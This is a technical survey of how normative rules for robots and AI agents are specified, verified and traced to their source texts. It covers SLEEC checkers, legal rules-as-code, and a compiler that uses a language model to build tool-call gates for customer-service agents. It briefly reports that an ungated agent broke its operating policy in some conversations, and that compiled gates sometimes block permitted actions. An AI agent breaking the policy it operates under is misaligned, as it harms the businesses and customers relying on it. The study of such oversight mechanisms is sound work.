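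LEGOS-SLEEC looks for five kinds of problem. A rule has a vacuous conflict if triggering it always breaks some rule. A situational conflict arises only in particular circumstances, and a redundant rule forbids nothing that the other rules allow. To check for the remaining two problems, people must first describe specific behaviour. Rules are insufficient if they allow behaviour listed as a concern, and too restrictive if they rule out behaviour that the system needs.

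The last check offers some protection for permissions. The care home could list "the robot enters after a fall" as necessary behaviour, and the tool would flag the rules if they made it impossible. But the check passes if even one possible run contains the behaviour. Rules that let the robot in after some falls but not others would therefore pass, although they would fail the modal refinement check if entry were a must step.

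Feng and colleagues tested the tool on nine systems, including care robots, a drone that looks for tree disease and a hospital triage system. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers worked in small teams to write 233 rules, with 15 to 39 for each system. The rules contained 111 "unless" clauses in total. The teams reviewed their rules by hand before the tool checked them, then judged whether each problem it reported was real.

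| Problem | Judged real | Judged spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Situational conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
| Too restrictive | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficient | 38 | 6 |

The exact number of real problems is uncertain. Those in this breakdown add up to 68, but Feng and colleagues' abstract gives 62, and the problems in their account of repairs add up to 63. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 for what appears to be the same set of 233 rules.

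The conflicts are the best evidence for automatic checking. Each involved two or three rules and depended on only two or three of the system's 20 to 33 measures. Human reviewers had already missed them, and testing a few random scenarios could easily have missed them too. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the tool can still miss conflicts that arise only through obligations triggered later.

The 38 cases of insufficiency depend more on the people involved, because the tool can find a gap only if someone has thought of the behaviour that would reveal it. Everyone who wrote rules was a co-author of the paper, although none of them developed the tool. The study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the problems another round of manual review would have found.

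People also have to understand what a checker reports. For two conflicting rules about a fall, FDR prints the fall, two readings of the emergency level and a string of ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain such output and suggest repairs. Two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair each of two rule sets. Each group fixed two of four errors without the language model and all four with it, although one group needed the full 25 minutes to do so. The study counted a rule set as finished once it had no conflicts, and the model could suggest removing a rule, so a group could succeed by deleting a duty that the norm requires.

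Kolyakov and colleagues instead cut irrelevant measures from the tool's reports. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each solved problems with the old and new versions, and all four were faster with the new one. But they worked on a different system with each version, and the new version also completed code automatically, so the shorter reports may not explain the whole improvement.

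None of these checks compares a rule with the norm behind it. When discussing the smoke-alarm conflict, Calinescu and colleagues describe the ban on calling as lasting 3 minutes, but in their printed rule it lasts 4. With either number, the rule has the correct form and conflicts with the alarm rule. A satisfiability checker therefore can't determine which number is right, though a lawyer who knew what the team had agreed on could.

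### Testing enforcement while the robot runs

The evaluation of SLEEC@run.time instead tested whether the software derives the right duties from its rules. The team interviewed four researchers, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, about the nine rules for the rehabilitation robot and changed several rules in response. The team then generated 750 test cases with random values for the conditions, and the system produced the expected duties in every one. A complete cycle took 76 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with time limits measured in minutes.

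The team worked out the expected duties from the same rules, using the same reading of "unless" as the software. The tests are good evidence that the program applies this reading correctly, but they don't test whether the reading or the rules are right.

One printed rule covers a patient who wants privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot must ask for the patient's consent to leave the door open, but a final exception says it does nothing if "permission was not asked". Read literally, the rule prevents the robot from ever asking, because it does nothing until it has asked. The word "not" is probably a slip, and the running code may not contain it. If the code did contain it, the test would still pass, because the expected answer would also be "do nothing".

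### Comparing the translations

Feng and colleagues sketch a proof that their translation into first-order logic is correct, meaning that some run satisfies a set of rules and listed behaviours exactly when the translated formula has a solution. But the theorem starts from a "normalized" form of the language, in which an earlier step has already replaced each "unless" with ordinary conditions. That step also determines how several "unless" clauses combine, so the theorem can't show that Feng and colleagues grouped them as the rule's writers intended.

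Neither Feng and colleagues nor Calinescu and colleagues prove that the first-order formula and the tock-CSP process always give the same verdicts. Feng and colleagues didn't compare the two tools' results numerically because the tools define conflicts and redundancies differently. They compared their results on vacuous conflicts with those of AutoCheck, an earlier tool that also uses satisfiability checking, but there were no vacuous conflicts to find.

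The first-order and classical translations can't be proved equivalent in general, because they disagree about some rules with several "unless" parts, such as the rehabilitation robot's mealtime rule. By default, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. If the patient is asleep, it wakes them gently, and if they are in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. Finally, if there is a risk of hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

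The three conditions allow eight combinations. Two are impossible, because nobody is awake and in REM sleep at once. The readings agree on four of the other six and disagree on these two:

| Patient | Each condition needs the earlier ones | Last true condition decides |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, at risk | Remind them to eat | Alert a nurse |
| Asleep but not in REM sleep, at risk | Wake them gently | Alert a nurse |

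Either column could match what the rehabilitation centre wants. A patient who is awake may only need to eat, so a reminder could be enough, but some centres might want a nurse to know about the risk anyway. If a team checked this rule with LEGOS-SLEEC and then enforced it with SLEEC@run.time, the robot would run a different rule from the one they had checked.

A form of differential testing that runs the same rules through two translations and compares the verdicts would expose this. The comparison can cover every case for "unless" conditions, since a rule with three of them has only eight combinations of true and false. Someone then has to ask the rule's writers about each disagreement. The writers can prevent the problem by using a single explicit condition, such as "unless (refuses and not hitHead)", so that there are no separate conditions to group.

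Checking timing requires scenarios chosen for that purpose. Suppose the home robot's user falls, gets up and falls again 3 minutes later. In the first-order translation, each fall has its own four-minute limit, so the robot must call within 4 minutes of the first fall. A process that restarted its count at the second fall would also allow a call 6 minutes after the first. In another useful scenario, the user assents at the moment of the fall and withdraws the assent a minute later. Feng and colleagues' formula uses the value of assent at the moment of the fall, so the duty to call remains. SLEEC@run.time re-evaluates its rules when a condition changes, so it may no longer list the call among the robot's duties.

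Agreement between two translations is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both may have lost the same thing. The rule language has no response that means "may", so if someone forgot to write a permission as an exception, every translation would omit it and require the robot to stay outside.

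## Trace links from clause to rule

Going back to the written policy can reveal a permission that every translation omits. Someone who writes the implementing rule next to each clause will find no rule for "after a fall, entry is allowed."

These notes are trace links, which come from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a system has to do. In 1994, Gotel and Finkelstein gave the field its usual definition of traceability, the ability to follow a requirement forwards and backwards through its whole life. A forward link leads from a clause to the rules made from it, and a backward link leads from a rule to the clause that justifies it. *Maintain bidirectional traceability of requirements*, a page on engineering practice by the consultancy wibas, explains that links in both directions help to establish whether lower-level requirements fully address every source requirement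 and whether each lower-level requirement has a valid source.

Gotel and Finkelstein also distinguish a requirement's life before it enters the specification, including its origin, from its life afterwards. A link from a rule to clause 1 of the care-robot policy shows that the policy sets a limit of 2 minutes, but not why. If a doctor chose the limit on medical grounds, an engineer whose telephone system is too slow to meet it has to replace the system. If someone just picked a round number, the care home might agree to 3 minutes.

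### Rules that keep the structure of the law

Researchers in AI and law have a stricter ideal, called isomorphism. *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) requires every rule to come from a single self-contained unit of the source text, though one unit may produce several rules.

Bench-Capon and Coenen allow several rules per unit because executable languages are often less expressive than legal prose. In their example, a subsection makes someone P "if, and only if, he is Q or R and S". Prolog, a logic programming language, needs one rule for Q and another for R and S together. They therefore first write the subsection as a single rule in a richer intermediate language, and software then compiles it into smaller pieces. The intermediate rule also records which reading was chosen, since the subsection could mean "Q, or both R and S" or "S, and either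 Q or R".

The main practical benefit is easier maintenance. Bench-Capon and Coenen worked on a system for compensation claims against British Coal and expected it to need up to about 100 updates a year because of court judgments, new regulations, policy decisions and changes in medical opinion. If the rules follow the structure of the law, an engineer can trace an amended section to its rules and replace only those. Bench-Capon and Coenen acknowledge that their encouraging experience is a single case and that only wider testing could confirm the benefits.

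Legislation often makes isomorphism difficult by putting a rule and its exception in different places. Prakken and Schrickx (1991), in *Isomorphic models for rules and exceptions in legislation*, give an example from the Dutch penal code. Section 287 set a maximum sentence of 15 years for killing someone on purpose, while section 154(4) set a maximum of 12 years for killing someone in a duel to the death. Section 287 doesn't mention duels. In standard logic, both rules would apply to a duel and give different maximums, so the encoder has to write section 287 as

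killing ∧ on purpose ∧ ¬duel → maximum 15 years

This rule now draws on two sections. A section of the Dutch civil code causes more trouble because it gives the rules on renting business premises priority over conflicting rules for other kinds of contract. In standard logic, every rule that might conflict therefore needs an extra condition.

Prakken and Schrickx show that the sections can stay separate in a logic that withdraws a conclusion when an exception applies. One method gives priority to the more specific rule. But the software has to identify which rule is more specific, and section 154(4) doesn't explicitly require the killing to be intentional. Prakken and Schrickx therefore add a sensible rule that is in neither section: anyone who fights a duel to the death intends to kill.

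Trace links are still possible without isomorphism. An engineer who has to merge two sections into one rule can link the rule to both. When either section is amended, the links show which rule to check, but the engineer can't replace that rule without rereading the other section.

Marek Sergot, a pioneer of encoding law in logic, raised a different objection. After years of amendments, a statute may be so badly organised that its structure no longer reflects the subject, and isomorphic rules will reproduce that disorganisation. Bench-Capon and Coenen reply that legislators will probably keep amending the same text, so anyone who reorganises the rules will have to reinterpret them after each amendment. The experts who check the rules also know the statute in its existing order. This is a good reason to keep the structure of a law that changes often, but a weaker one for a text that rarely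 changes.

One clause can also have several defensible readings. *Legal interpretation in expert systems* (1993) points out that this conflicts with isomorphism and proposes a model that allows more than one meaning. In the care-robot policy, a refusal might end the duty to call for help, or it might ban the call. A system that stores both readings needs two rules for the same clause, and their links should mark them as alternatives. Otherwise, someone following the links could conclude that both rules apply.

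### A coverage matrix for the care robot

To check coverage, a reviewer first divides the policy into numbered clauses that each make a single statement. The reviewer should mark any clause that needs no rule, such as an introduction, and give the reason. At every compilation step, the reviewer then links each remaining clause to its rules and lists any clauses or rules left unlinked.

The care-robot policy has five atomic clauses. R1 to R5 are the structured rules for these clauses, and L1 to L4 are the formulas in the logic without a clock. L4 combines the ban on entry with the permission to enter after a fall. Suppose a faulty compiler then produces two rules for the gate. G1 blocks a call for help if the resident has refused. G2 blocks entry to the bedroom unless the resident has fallen or another reason on the list applies.

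| Atomic clause | Structured rules | Logic without a clock | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a. After a fall, call within 2 minutes unless the resident refuses | R1 | L1 | G1 |
| 1b. A refusal doesn't count after a blow to the head | R2 | L2 | None |
| 2. If the call is late, alert the nurse at once | R3 | L3 | None |
| 3a. Don't enter the bedroom without good reason | R4 | L4 | G2 |
| 3b. After a fall, entry is allowed | R5 | L4 | G2 |
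| Coverage | 5/5 (100%) | 5/5 (100%) | 3/5 (60%) |

The empty cells correctly show that the gate does not implement clauses 1b and 2. But the table also marks clause 1a as covered, although G1 implements only the exception and the gate never requires a call. G1 also blocks the call when a resident refuses help after hitting their head, even though clause 1b requires a call in that case. Deleting G1 would make the robot safer, but it would reduce coverage to 40%.

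The perfect score for the logic is misleading too, because the formulas have lost the 2-minute deadline. Both problems arise because a clause can contain several normative constructs, and a link to any one of them makes the whole clause look covered. The solution is to link the constructs:

| Construct | Clause | Structured rules | Logic without a clock | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to call | 1a | R1 | L1 | None |
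| 2-minute deadline | 1a | R1 | None | None |
| Exception for a refusal | 1a | R1 | L1 | G1 |
| Exception to that exception | 1b | R2 | L2 | None |
| Duty to alert the nurse after a late call | 2 | R3 | L3 | None |
| "At once" | 2 | R3 | None | None |
| Ban on entry | 3a | R4 | L4 | G2 |
| Exception for good reasons | 3a | R4 | L4 | G2 |
| Permission after a fall | 3b | R5 | L4 | G2 |
| Priority of the permission over the ban | 3b | R5 | L4 | G2 |
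| Coverage | | 10/10 (100%) | 8/10 (80%) | 5/10 (50%) |

The table now shows both missing deadlines. It also shows the problem with G1, because the gate contains an exception to a duty but not the duty itself. A simple program could search the table for every exception that appears without the norm it qualifies.

The empty cells matter more than the percentages. Losing the duty to call is much worse than losing the words "at once", but each counts as one construct out of ten. The percentages also depend on how the policy is divided into constructs.

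The second table still contains one error. It counts L3 as a rule for alerting the nurse, but L3 has no deadline and so never takes effect. An engineer can find this error by testing the formula or analysing it with a solver, but not by looking at the links.

Tracing from rules back to clauses reveals a rule that no clause states. The structured rules list three good reasons for entry, and the policy mentions none of them. An engineer could link the list to "good reason" in clause 3a, but this would explain only why the list exists. To explain why it has these three entries, the link has to lead to the person who chose them.

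### Catala, DataLex and aircraft software

Catala programmers write the code for each paragraph of a statute beside the paragraph itself. Merigoux and colleagues want a one-to-one correspondence between the two, and Catala lets programmers keep a general rule and its exceptions where the statute puts them. Some code still corresponds to no paragraph. Before encoding the tax rules on home sales, for example, the programmer has to declare the taxpayers and their periods of ownership as data, because the statute leaves them implicit.

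The paragraphs also depend on each other. One raises the cap on untaxed profit to $500,000 for a surviving spouse who sells the home within two years of the other spouse's death. It applies only if, immediately before the death, the couple met the conditions in an earlier paragraph. An amendment to that earlier paragraph can therefore change the result for surviving spouses, even though the later paragraph and the code beside it stay the same. To find everything that an amendment affects, an engineer needs links between paragraphs as well as from paragraphs to code.

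Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2022), in *Explainable AI (XAI) in Rules as Code (RaC)*, describe DataLex, an Australasian Legal Information Institute system for encoding legislation. Its rules are written in a language close to English, generally with one rule for each provision. Links can also reach individual paragraphs. Section 114 of Australia's Patents Act applies if its paragraphs (a), (b) and (c) all apply, and each paragraph has its own place in the encoded structure. When a DataLex program displays a question, the user can ask why and see the rule that prompted it. The software automatically links any reference to a statute or case to the institute's online copy, but if a rule cites the wrong section, the link will presumably open the wrong section.

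Mowbray and colleagues value traceability mainly because it lets outside experts audit the coded rules. They also describe a more radical option, drafting legislation in a restricted format that a computer can run directly. A lawyer would then have no separate code to compare with the law. This would work best for new legislation, because if an existing statute were rewritten in the format, a lawyer would still have to compare the new wording with the old.

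DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, is stricter. It requires developers of critical systems to trace requirements down to the source code and back up. It calls a requirement "derived" if it doesn't trace directly to a higher-level one. Developers have to explain why each derived requirement exists and send it to the people who assess the whole system's safety. Under a similar rule for care robots, the care home would review the list of good reasons.

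For the most critical software, DO-178C also covers what the compiler adds, such as a check that no programmer wrote. Developers have to separately verify any object code (the instructions that the processor runs) that they can't trace directly to the source code.

Policy compilers also add things, such as the NOMOS gate's defaults for missing facts. These defaults can decide real cases even if no clause of the written policy mentions them. A backward trace should therefore cover defaults as well as rules.

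### Links made by a language model

Linking every construct by hand takes a lot of work, so it would help if a language model could do it. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, use one to turn legislation into Python code that records where each piece of text came from. They used 332 paragraphs from the data breach notification laws of 13 US states. For each new paragraph, their method selects similar paragraphs that people have already encoded and gives them to the model as examples.

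One Maryland provision lets a company delay the notice if giving it would impede a criminal investigation, but requires the notice as soon as reasonably practicable once that risk has passed. The Python version stores the permission and the later duty as separate rules. It gives the subsection number for each condition, marks the permission as an exception to the duty to notify, and records that the later duty follows from the delay. These links between constructs are much like those in the second table for the care robot.

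Singhal and Breaux checked 21 features of each sampled provision against versions they had encoded by hand. They developed the method on six states' laws and also tested it on the other seven. The generated code passed 89.4% of the tests. Of the model's answers, 82.2% were correct (precision), and the model found 88.7% of the correct answers (recall). These figures cover the whole representation, including the type of each rule and its conditions, so they don't show how often the links alone are right. All 13 laws also deal with the same subject.

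Even a published example can be hard to follow. In the printed code for Maryland, the "target" of each cross-reference is the rule that contains the reference, not the provision it refers to. The field may just be oddly named, but if it isn't, a program that follows the reference will return to the rule it started from.

For an audit of coverage, false links do more harm than missing ones. Suppose a policy has 100 clauses, of which 90 have one rule each and 10 have none. A model finds 81 of the 90 correct links and adds 5 false ones, each to a different clause that has no rule. Its precision is 81/86, or 94%, and its recall is 81/90, or 90%. The auditor then checks the 14 clauses that have no link. Nine of them do have a rule, so checking them wastes a little time, and five are real gaps. The auditor doesn't check the other five gaps, because false links make those clauses look covered. An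 evaluation of such a model should therefore report how many of the real gaps it leaves unlinked.

### Correct links to wrong rules

A trace link shows that someone, or some program, connected a clause with a rule. The two can still mean different things.

Bench-Capon and Coenen's main example illustrates this, apparently by accident. Section 86 of the British Mines and Quarries Act 1954 requires safe conditions in *all* buildings on the surface of a mine. The rule linked to it compiles into four smaller rules. Under one, a manager complies with the Act if responsible for a safe building that isn't a workplace. Under another, a manager doesn't comply if responsible for an unsafe building. A manager responsible for one building of each kind therefore both complies and doesn't comply. The compiled rules have lost the word "all", although every link is in place. The program may have processed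 only one building at a time, which would avoid the contradiction, but something else would then have to combine the results.

The link is also incomplete. The rule is labelled "Section 86", but its test for workplaces comes from section 87. Someone who amended section 87 and followed only the labels could miss the rule.

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process*, print a participant's encoding of the Italian law on homicide. The law sets a sentence of at least 21 years, but the participant's rule sets it to exactly 21 years. A construct matrix would miss this error because it would show a penalty in both the law and the code. Giving "at least" its own row would expose the error, but the table will always leave out some smaller unit of meaning.

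Some losses can't be found by tracing links from clause to rule. Cristani and colleagues warn that coders may leave out exceptions they find obvious, such as the fact that a ban on running is irrelevant to people who can't run. If the source text doesn't mention the exception either, the omission leaves no clause without a rule.

Several encodings can have equally good links and still work differently. In *Isomorphism and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon and Gordon encode part of German family law that requires close relatives to support each other. Four other sections limit this duty: the claimant must be needy, the relative must be able to pay, the need must not result from the claimant's own immoral behaviour, and the payment must not cause undue hardship.

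In one encoding, each limit is a rule that concludes there is no duty, which contradicts the general rule. In another, each limit switches the general rule off. Both have one rule for each section, so their coverage matrices would look the same. Suppose Gertrude is needy and her relative Max can't afford to support her. Under the first encoding, there are arguments for and against a duty, and someone has to decide which standard of proof applies. Under the second, the argument for a duty no longer applies, so there is nothing to weigh.

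Bench-Capon and Gordon explain that an office using the first encoding might tell every close relative that they have to pay and what the four grounds for appeal are. With the second, staff would have to consider hardship and immoral behaviour during the routine check of the relative's finances. The experts who encoded legislation in Bench-Capon and Gordon's wider project tended to prefer the second approach, although it adds cross-references between sections that the statute doesn't contain.

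The printed version of the second encoding also has a broken reference. Its exceptions switch off a rule called "R1", but the general rule is called "R3a". The diagrams use the right name, so this is probably a misprint. A program that checks links would find it immediately, but choosing between the two encodings requires someone who knows how the law is supposed to work.

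## Experiments on people and language models that encode norms

Bench-Capon and Gordon's two versions of German family law show that the same sections can become different rules. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants encode the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act to find out how much coders differ in practice. The three had already worked together on a larger project about encoding legislation.

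### Three coders and one statute

The coders used Turnip, a language based on defeasible deontic logic. It has operators for obligations, permissions and prohibitions, and one rule can override another. A coder first defines "atoms", true-or-false statements such as "the work is a computer program", and then combines them into if-then rules.

In the first week, the coders worked alone on four sections that allow people to use a work without the owner's permission, for purposes such as study, parody or news reporting. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on a list of atoms. They then worked alone on three other sections, which cover what copyright protects and how people infringe it. They had up to 7.5 hours each week for coding.

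Witt and colleagues measured similarity by dividing the number of items that two coders shared by the average number the two had written. If one coder writes 60 atoms and another writes 40, and 10 match, the similarity is 10/50, or 20%. They calculated it before and after cleaning the files by removing words such as "the", putting verbs into the present tense, standardising capital letters and correcting rules that would not run.

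| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's introduction describes the increase from 4.27% to 57.64% as a rise in the similarity of rules, but the figures are for atoms. That increase is not very surprising, because all three coders had the same list of atoms in the second week. The figures for rules are more informative, since each coder wrote the rules alone. Even with a shared vocabulary and cleaned files, the average similarity of rules was below 40%.

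The experiment can't show how much the meeting helped, because the coders worked on different sections each week and no group skipped the meeting. With only three coders, the averages also depend heavily on individual habits. In the first week, for example, one coder wrote 106 atoms and another wrote 47 for the same sections.

### Different text and different meaning

The similarity measure compares text, so it can count two rules as different even when they mean the same thing. In Turnip, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. Some coders also split the law into finer pieces than others. One used a single atom for "research or study", while another wrote separate atoms for lecturing, teaching and other activities connected with each.

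Other differences affect the verdict. One section lists five matters that a decision-maker must consider when judging whether someone's use of a work for research or study is fair. Two coders marked these as obligations, but the third wrote them as ordinary statements, so in that version the decision-maker has no duty to consider them.

Witt and colleagues point out this difference but not another one in the same printed rules. Only one of the three versions includes the amount of the work copied, which is the fifth item on the list. Another version is labelled as covering items (a) to (e) but omits the amount. Unless the coders put the missing item in a rule that the paper doesn't print, two of the three programs would not distinguish a student who copied one page from a student who copied the whole book.

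Two encodings that Witt and colleagues consider equally sound can give different results. The owner of certain works has an exclusive right to rent out recordings of them, but this doesn't apply to computer programs. One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right and an exception removing it for computer programs. Suppose the system, Turnip, has no information on whether the work is a computer program. As the paper describes the logic, a rule applies only when all its conditions have been established, so the first encoding doesn't grant the right. The second does, because nothing has triggered the exception. The two would agree only if Turnip treated unknown facts as false.

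Some disagreements come from the law itself. Witt and colleagues propose resolving these with a process based on how Australian courts read statutes. The coder starts with the words, then considers the rest of the Act, then its purpose, and consults court decisions and the standard rules of interpretation if the meaning is still unclear. The coder then writes the rules and tests them on cases. The result is still not authoritative, because only a court can settle what an Australian statute means, and Australian courts don't answer hypothetical questions.

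So when two competent coders disagree, an auditor can't tell which of them has lost part of the law without a written interpretation to compare each version with. For the care-robot policy, this would state whether a refusal only ends the duty to call for help or also bans the call. A compiled rule that bans the call is too strict under the first interpretation but faithful to the second.

### Should an encoding choose one reading?

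Some theorists of legal translation would object to writing down a single interpretation, because they think a good translation should leave open every reading that the original text supports. This argument has some force for code too. A programmer who resolves an ambiguity decides for everyone who uses the program, even though the legislature may have left the wording vague on purpose, perhaps because the parties could not agree on anything clearer.

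Legal translators have debated for more than a century what a translation should preserve. When Virgile Rossel translated the Swiss Civil Code from German into French in 1907, critics attacked him for choosing natural French over a literal version. Today, legal translation theory has at least three answers:

- **The text.** The translator stays close to the wording and structure, and leaves ambiguities for the reader.
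- **The legal instrument.** The translator tries to give the law the same effect in both languages, which requires an understanding of its purpose and of how courts would apply it.
- **The function.** The translator writes what the intended users need, even if this means departing further from the original.

An Australian health statute says that an authority "must comply with the relevant guidelines". "Must" suggests a binding duty, but "guidelines" suggests advice. A coder who wanted to stay faithful to the text could preserve this ambiguity by naming the conclusion "must comply with guidelines" without marking it as an obligation. The program's user would then face the same question as a reader of the statute.

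Asking the user to resolve an ambiguity works best when the user is a lawyer. In an experiment by Escher and colleagues, computer science students tended to turn words such as "reasonable" into yes-or-no questions for the user. A member of the public may not know that case law bears on the answer, and gets little help from the program. The method also requires the coder to notice the ambiguity. Allen and Saxon found 48 readings of a two-sentence provision, some much more plausible than others, and few coders would think of all of them.

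A care robot has to act even if nobody has settled which of two readings of its policy is right, but it can sometimes comply with both. If a resident with no head injury refuses help, one reading permits a call and the other bans it, so the robot can comply with both by not calling. This doesn't work if the resident hit their head in a different fall yesterday. The policy says that a refusal doesn't count "if the resident has hit their head". If this includes yesterday's injury, the robot must call. If it doesn't, and a refusal bans the call, the robot must not call. No action complies with both readings, so the care home has to choose one or have staff decide each case.

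I think this means that keeping several readings suits software that advises lawyers but not software that acts alone. Even then, a coder can record the different readings and mark the one the program uses, so that anyone who measures its errors can see which standard applies.

### Language models that write Catala

The government and academic projects that use Catala depend on people to translate each statute by hand, which is laborious. Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, therefore built a benchmark to test how well language models can do this. They used legal texts that already had published Catala translations, set some aside to train models, and extended the usual measures of code quality.

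According to Heydari and Leowald, 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law in one study was syntactically valid, after the model had seen a few examples. They cite the figure as evidence that translating law into their own extension of Catala is feasible. But the figure measures only whether the code follows the language's grammar, not how much of it calculates the right tax.

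The cap on untaxed profit from home sales illustrates the difference. All of these programs could be syntactically valid:

| Model's code | Result for a single seller | Result for a qualifying couple |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| One zero missing from the general cap | $25,000 | $500,000 |
| The word "exception" missing | $250,000 | Conflict error |
| Couples' rule missing | $250,000 | $250,000 |

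A benchmark that checked only for valid syntax would give all four programs full marks. Comparing them with the published code would be better, but text similarity has the same weakness here as in Witt and colleagues' experiment. It could rate the second program, which differs from the correct one by a single character, above a correct program that differs on every line because it uses other variable names.

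*Large Language Models for Executable Tax Code Generation* (2024), from an earlier project, reports that documentation and better prompts helped models write Catala code that compiled, but that the models still had much difficulty reasoning about tax law because its meaning depends so much on context. The team responded by designing Dagger, a new language that handles context implicitly, more as legal documents do.

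Running the code on taxpayers whose correct tax is known tests its meaning directly. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025) uses a suitable dataset, SARA, which contains tax statutes and cases that people have encoded in Prolog. The hand-written program solves every case, so a researcher can compare a model's answer with a known amount. This comparison would expose the missing zero if a case involved a single seller with a large enough profit. Every score would also depend on how the people who wrote the Prolog version interpreted the statutes.

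### Candidate rules that cannot work

Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed count of translation defects. They work for a company, Corners, and haven't released their compiler, but they print every rule that it produced for their main tests, so readers can compare the rules with the policy. Their compiler for tool-call gates has four passes:

1. Software splits the policy into clauses and records the section each one comes from.
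2. A language model translates the clauses into candidate rules. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. Software checks each candidate against the list of available tools. It repairs or rejects candidates that can't work, and drops those that too few of the five runs produced.
4. Software writes out the remaining rules with their source clauses, together with a log of repairs and rejections.

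They applied it to the policies of an airline and a shop in τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The 79 candidates for the airline became 10 rules, and the 53 for the shop became 5. Most of this reduction is unrelated to errors, because five runs naturally produce many duplicates. The compiler merged 42 duplicate candidates for the airline and 45 for the shop.

The defects that Yu and colleagues call structural affected 36.7% of the airline candidates and 13.2% of the retail candidates:

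| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule requires the user's approval just to look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule checks information that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, with no way to narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29 of 79** | **7 of 53** |

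The first row is the authentication rule that blocked the two tools for looking up customers, so no conversation could have got past the start. The compiler fixed the rule by removing both tools from its list of blocked tools.

The check needs only the rule, the list of tools and a table of which tools can make each condition true, but it tests one rule at a time. Suppose the care robot had one rule that blocked the call for help until it had alerted the nurse, and another that blocked the alert until it had called for help. Each rule would pass the check, but together they would prevent the robot from doing either. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and constructed a pair of rules that shows it.

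The percentages count candidates rather than distinct mistakes. Five of the eight airline candidates in the third row attach the travel-insurance clause to the tool for changing flights, which doesn't take the information the rule needs. The model probably made this mistake once in each run. If so, a majority vote would have kept it, because voting only removes answers that change from run to run.

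Yu and colleagues also tested the compiler without its third pass, generating new candidates with the checks switched off. It produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not function, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not function. With all the checks on, no such rules remained. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the checks remove the same kinds of defect that define a rule as unable to function. The results without the checks are more useful, since they show that a developer who enforced the model's output directly would have had mostly broken rules.

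A larger model didn't solve the problem. The compiler used an open model with 26 billion parameters, but Yu and colleagues also tried a leading commercial model on the airline policy. Six of the commercial model's 91 candidate rules checked information that the tool didn't take. Another of its rules covered all 14 tools and required the agent to identify the customer. The airline has no tool for doing that, so the rule would have blocked every call.

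### Replaying rules on past conversations

A rule can pass all these checks and still reverse the meaning of the clause. In an earlier version of the compiler, the model wrote rules more freely, and for one policy it produced rules that blocked exactly what the policy allowed. Now the model can only choose a condition for blocking a tool from a fixed list. Yu and colleagues report that the reversals disappeared after this change, but the model can still choose the wrong condition.

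They found the reversed telecom rule, which banned payment requests while a bill was overdue, by replaying it on old conversations. They recorded an agent working without a gate, kept the conversations in which it completed its task, and ran the compiled rules on every tool call in them. A rule that blocks most of the calls in successful conversations is probably wrong.

The telecom rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. It also covered the tool for reactivating a phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 calls to the tool. So the condition made sense, and the mistake was attaching it to payment requests. Deleting the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction along with the error.

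This test is sensible, and it is easy to run because it needs no language model or invented scenarios. It caught an error that the structural checks had missed, but it has found only one reversed rule so far, in a policy that Yu and colleagues used during development. They flag a rule if it blocks at least 90% of the calls to a tool, and they chose that cutoff knowing that the telecom rule had blocked 95.9%. We don't know how many other reversed rules would fall below this threshold.

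No rule for the airline or the shop reached the threshold. The highest figure was for airline bookings, where the rules blocked 5 of 6 calls. The gate requires a new "yes" for each change, and most of the blocked airline calls were second changes that the agent made after the customer said "yes" only once.

A successful conversation can also contain real violations. According to a separate set of rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand, the agent broke the policy in 17 of its 98 successful airline conversations and 52 of its 239 successful retail conversations. A rule that blocks calls in those conversations may be working correctly.

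More importantly, replaying successful conversations can reveal only rules that are too strict. If the compiler leaves out a prohibition, nothing blocks the calls that the prohibition should have banned, and the replay shows no problem. A compiler that lost the care robot's whole ban on entering the bedroom would get a perfect result.

### Rules that work but are wrong

The airline policy includes the clause "Basic economy flights cannot be modified." The compiler turned this into a rule that blocks the tool for modifying flights whenever the customer has a basic economy ticket. But changing cabins also requires this tool, and another clause lets basic economy passengers do that if they keep the same flights. The rule therefore blocks upgrades that the airline allows.

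None of the automatic steps caught this error. The rule passed the structural checks because the tool exists and takes the right information. It also passed the vote and stayed below the 90% threshold in the replay.

Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules didn't reveal it either, because they contain the same mistake. When the team ran both sets of rules on the recorded airline conversations, the hand-written rules also refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules refused. The resulting perfect precision shows only that the two sets agree. The team found the error by having another language model review refused calls with the full policy, then checking its objections against the conversations. In that sample, the basic-economy rule had blocked 15 attempts to change only the cabin, and at least four of those refusals were wrong.

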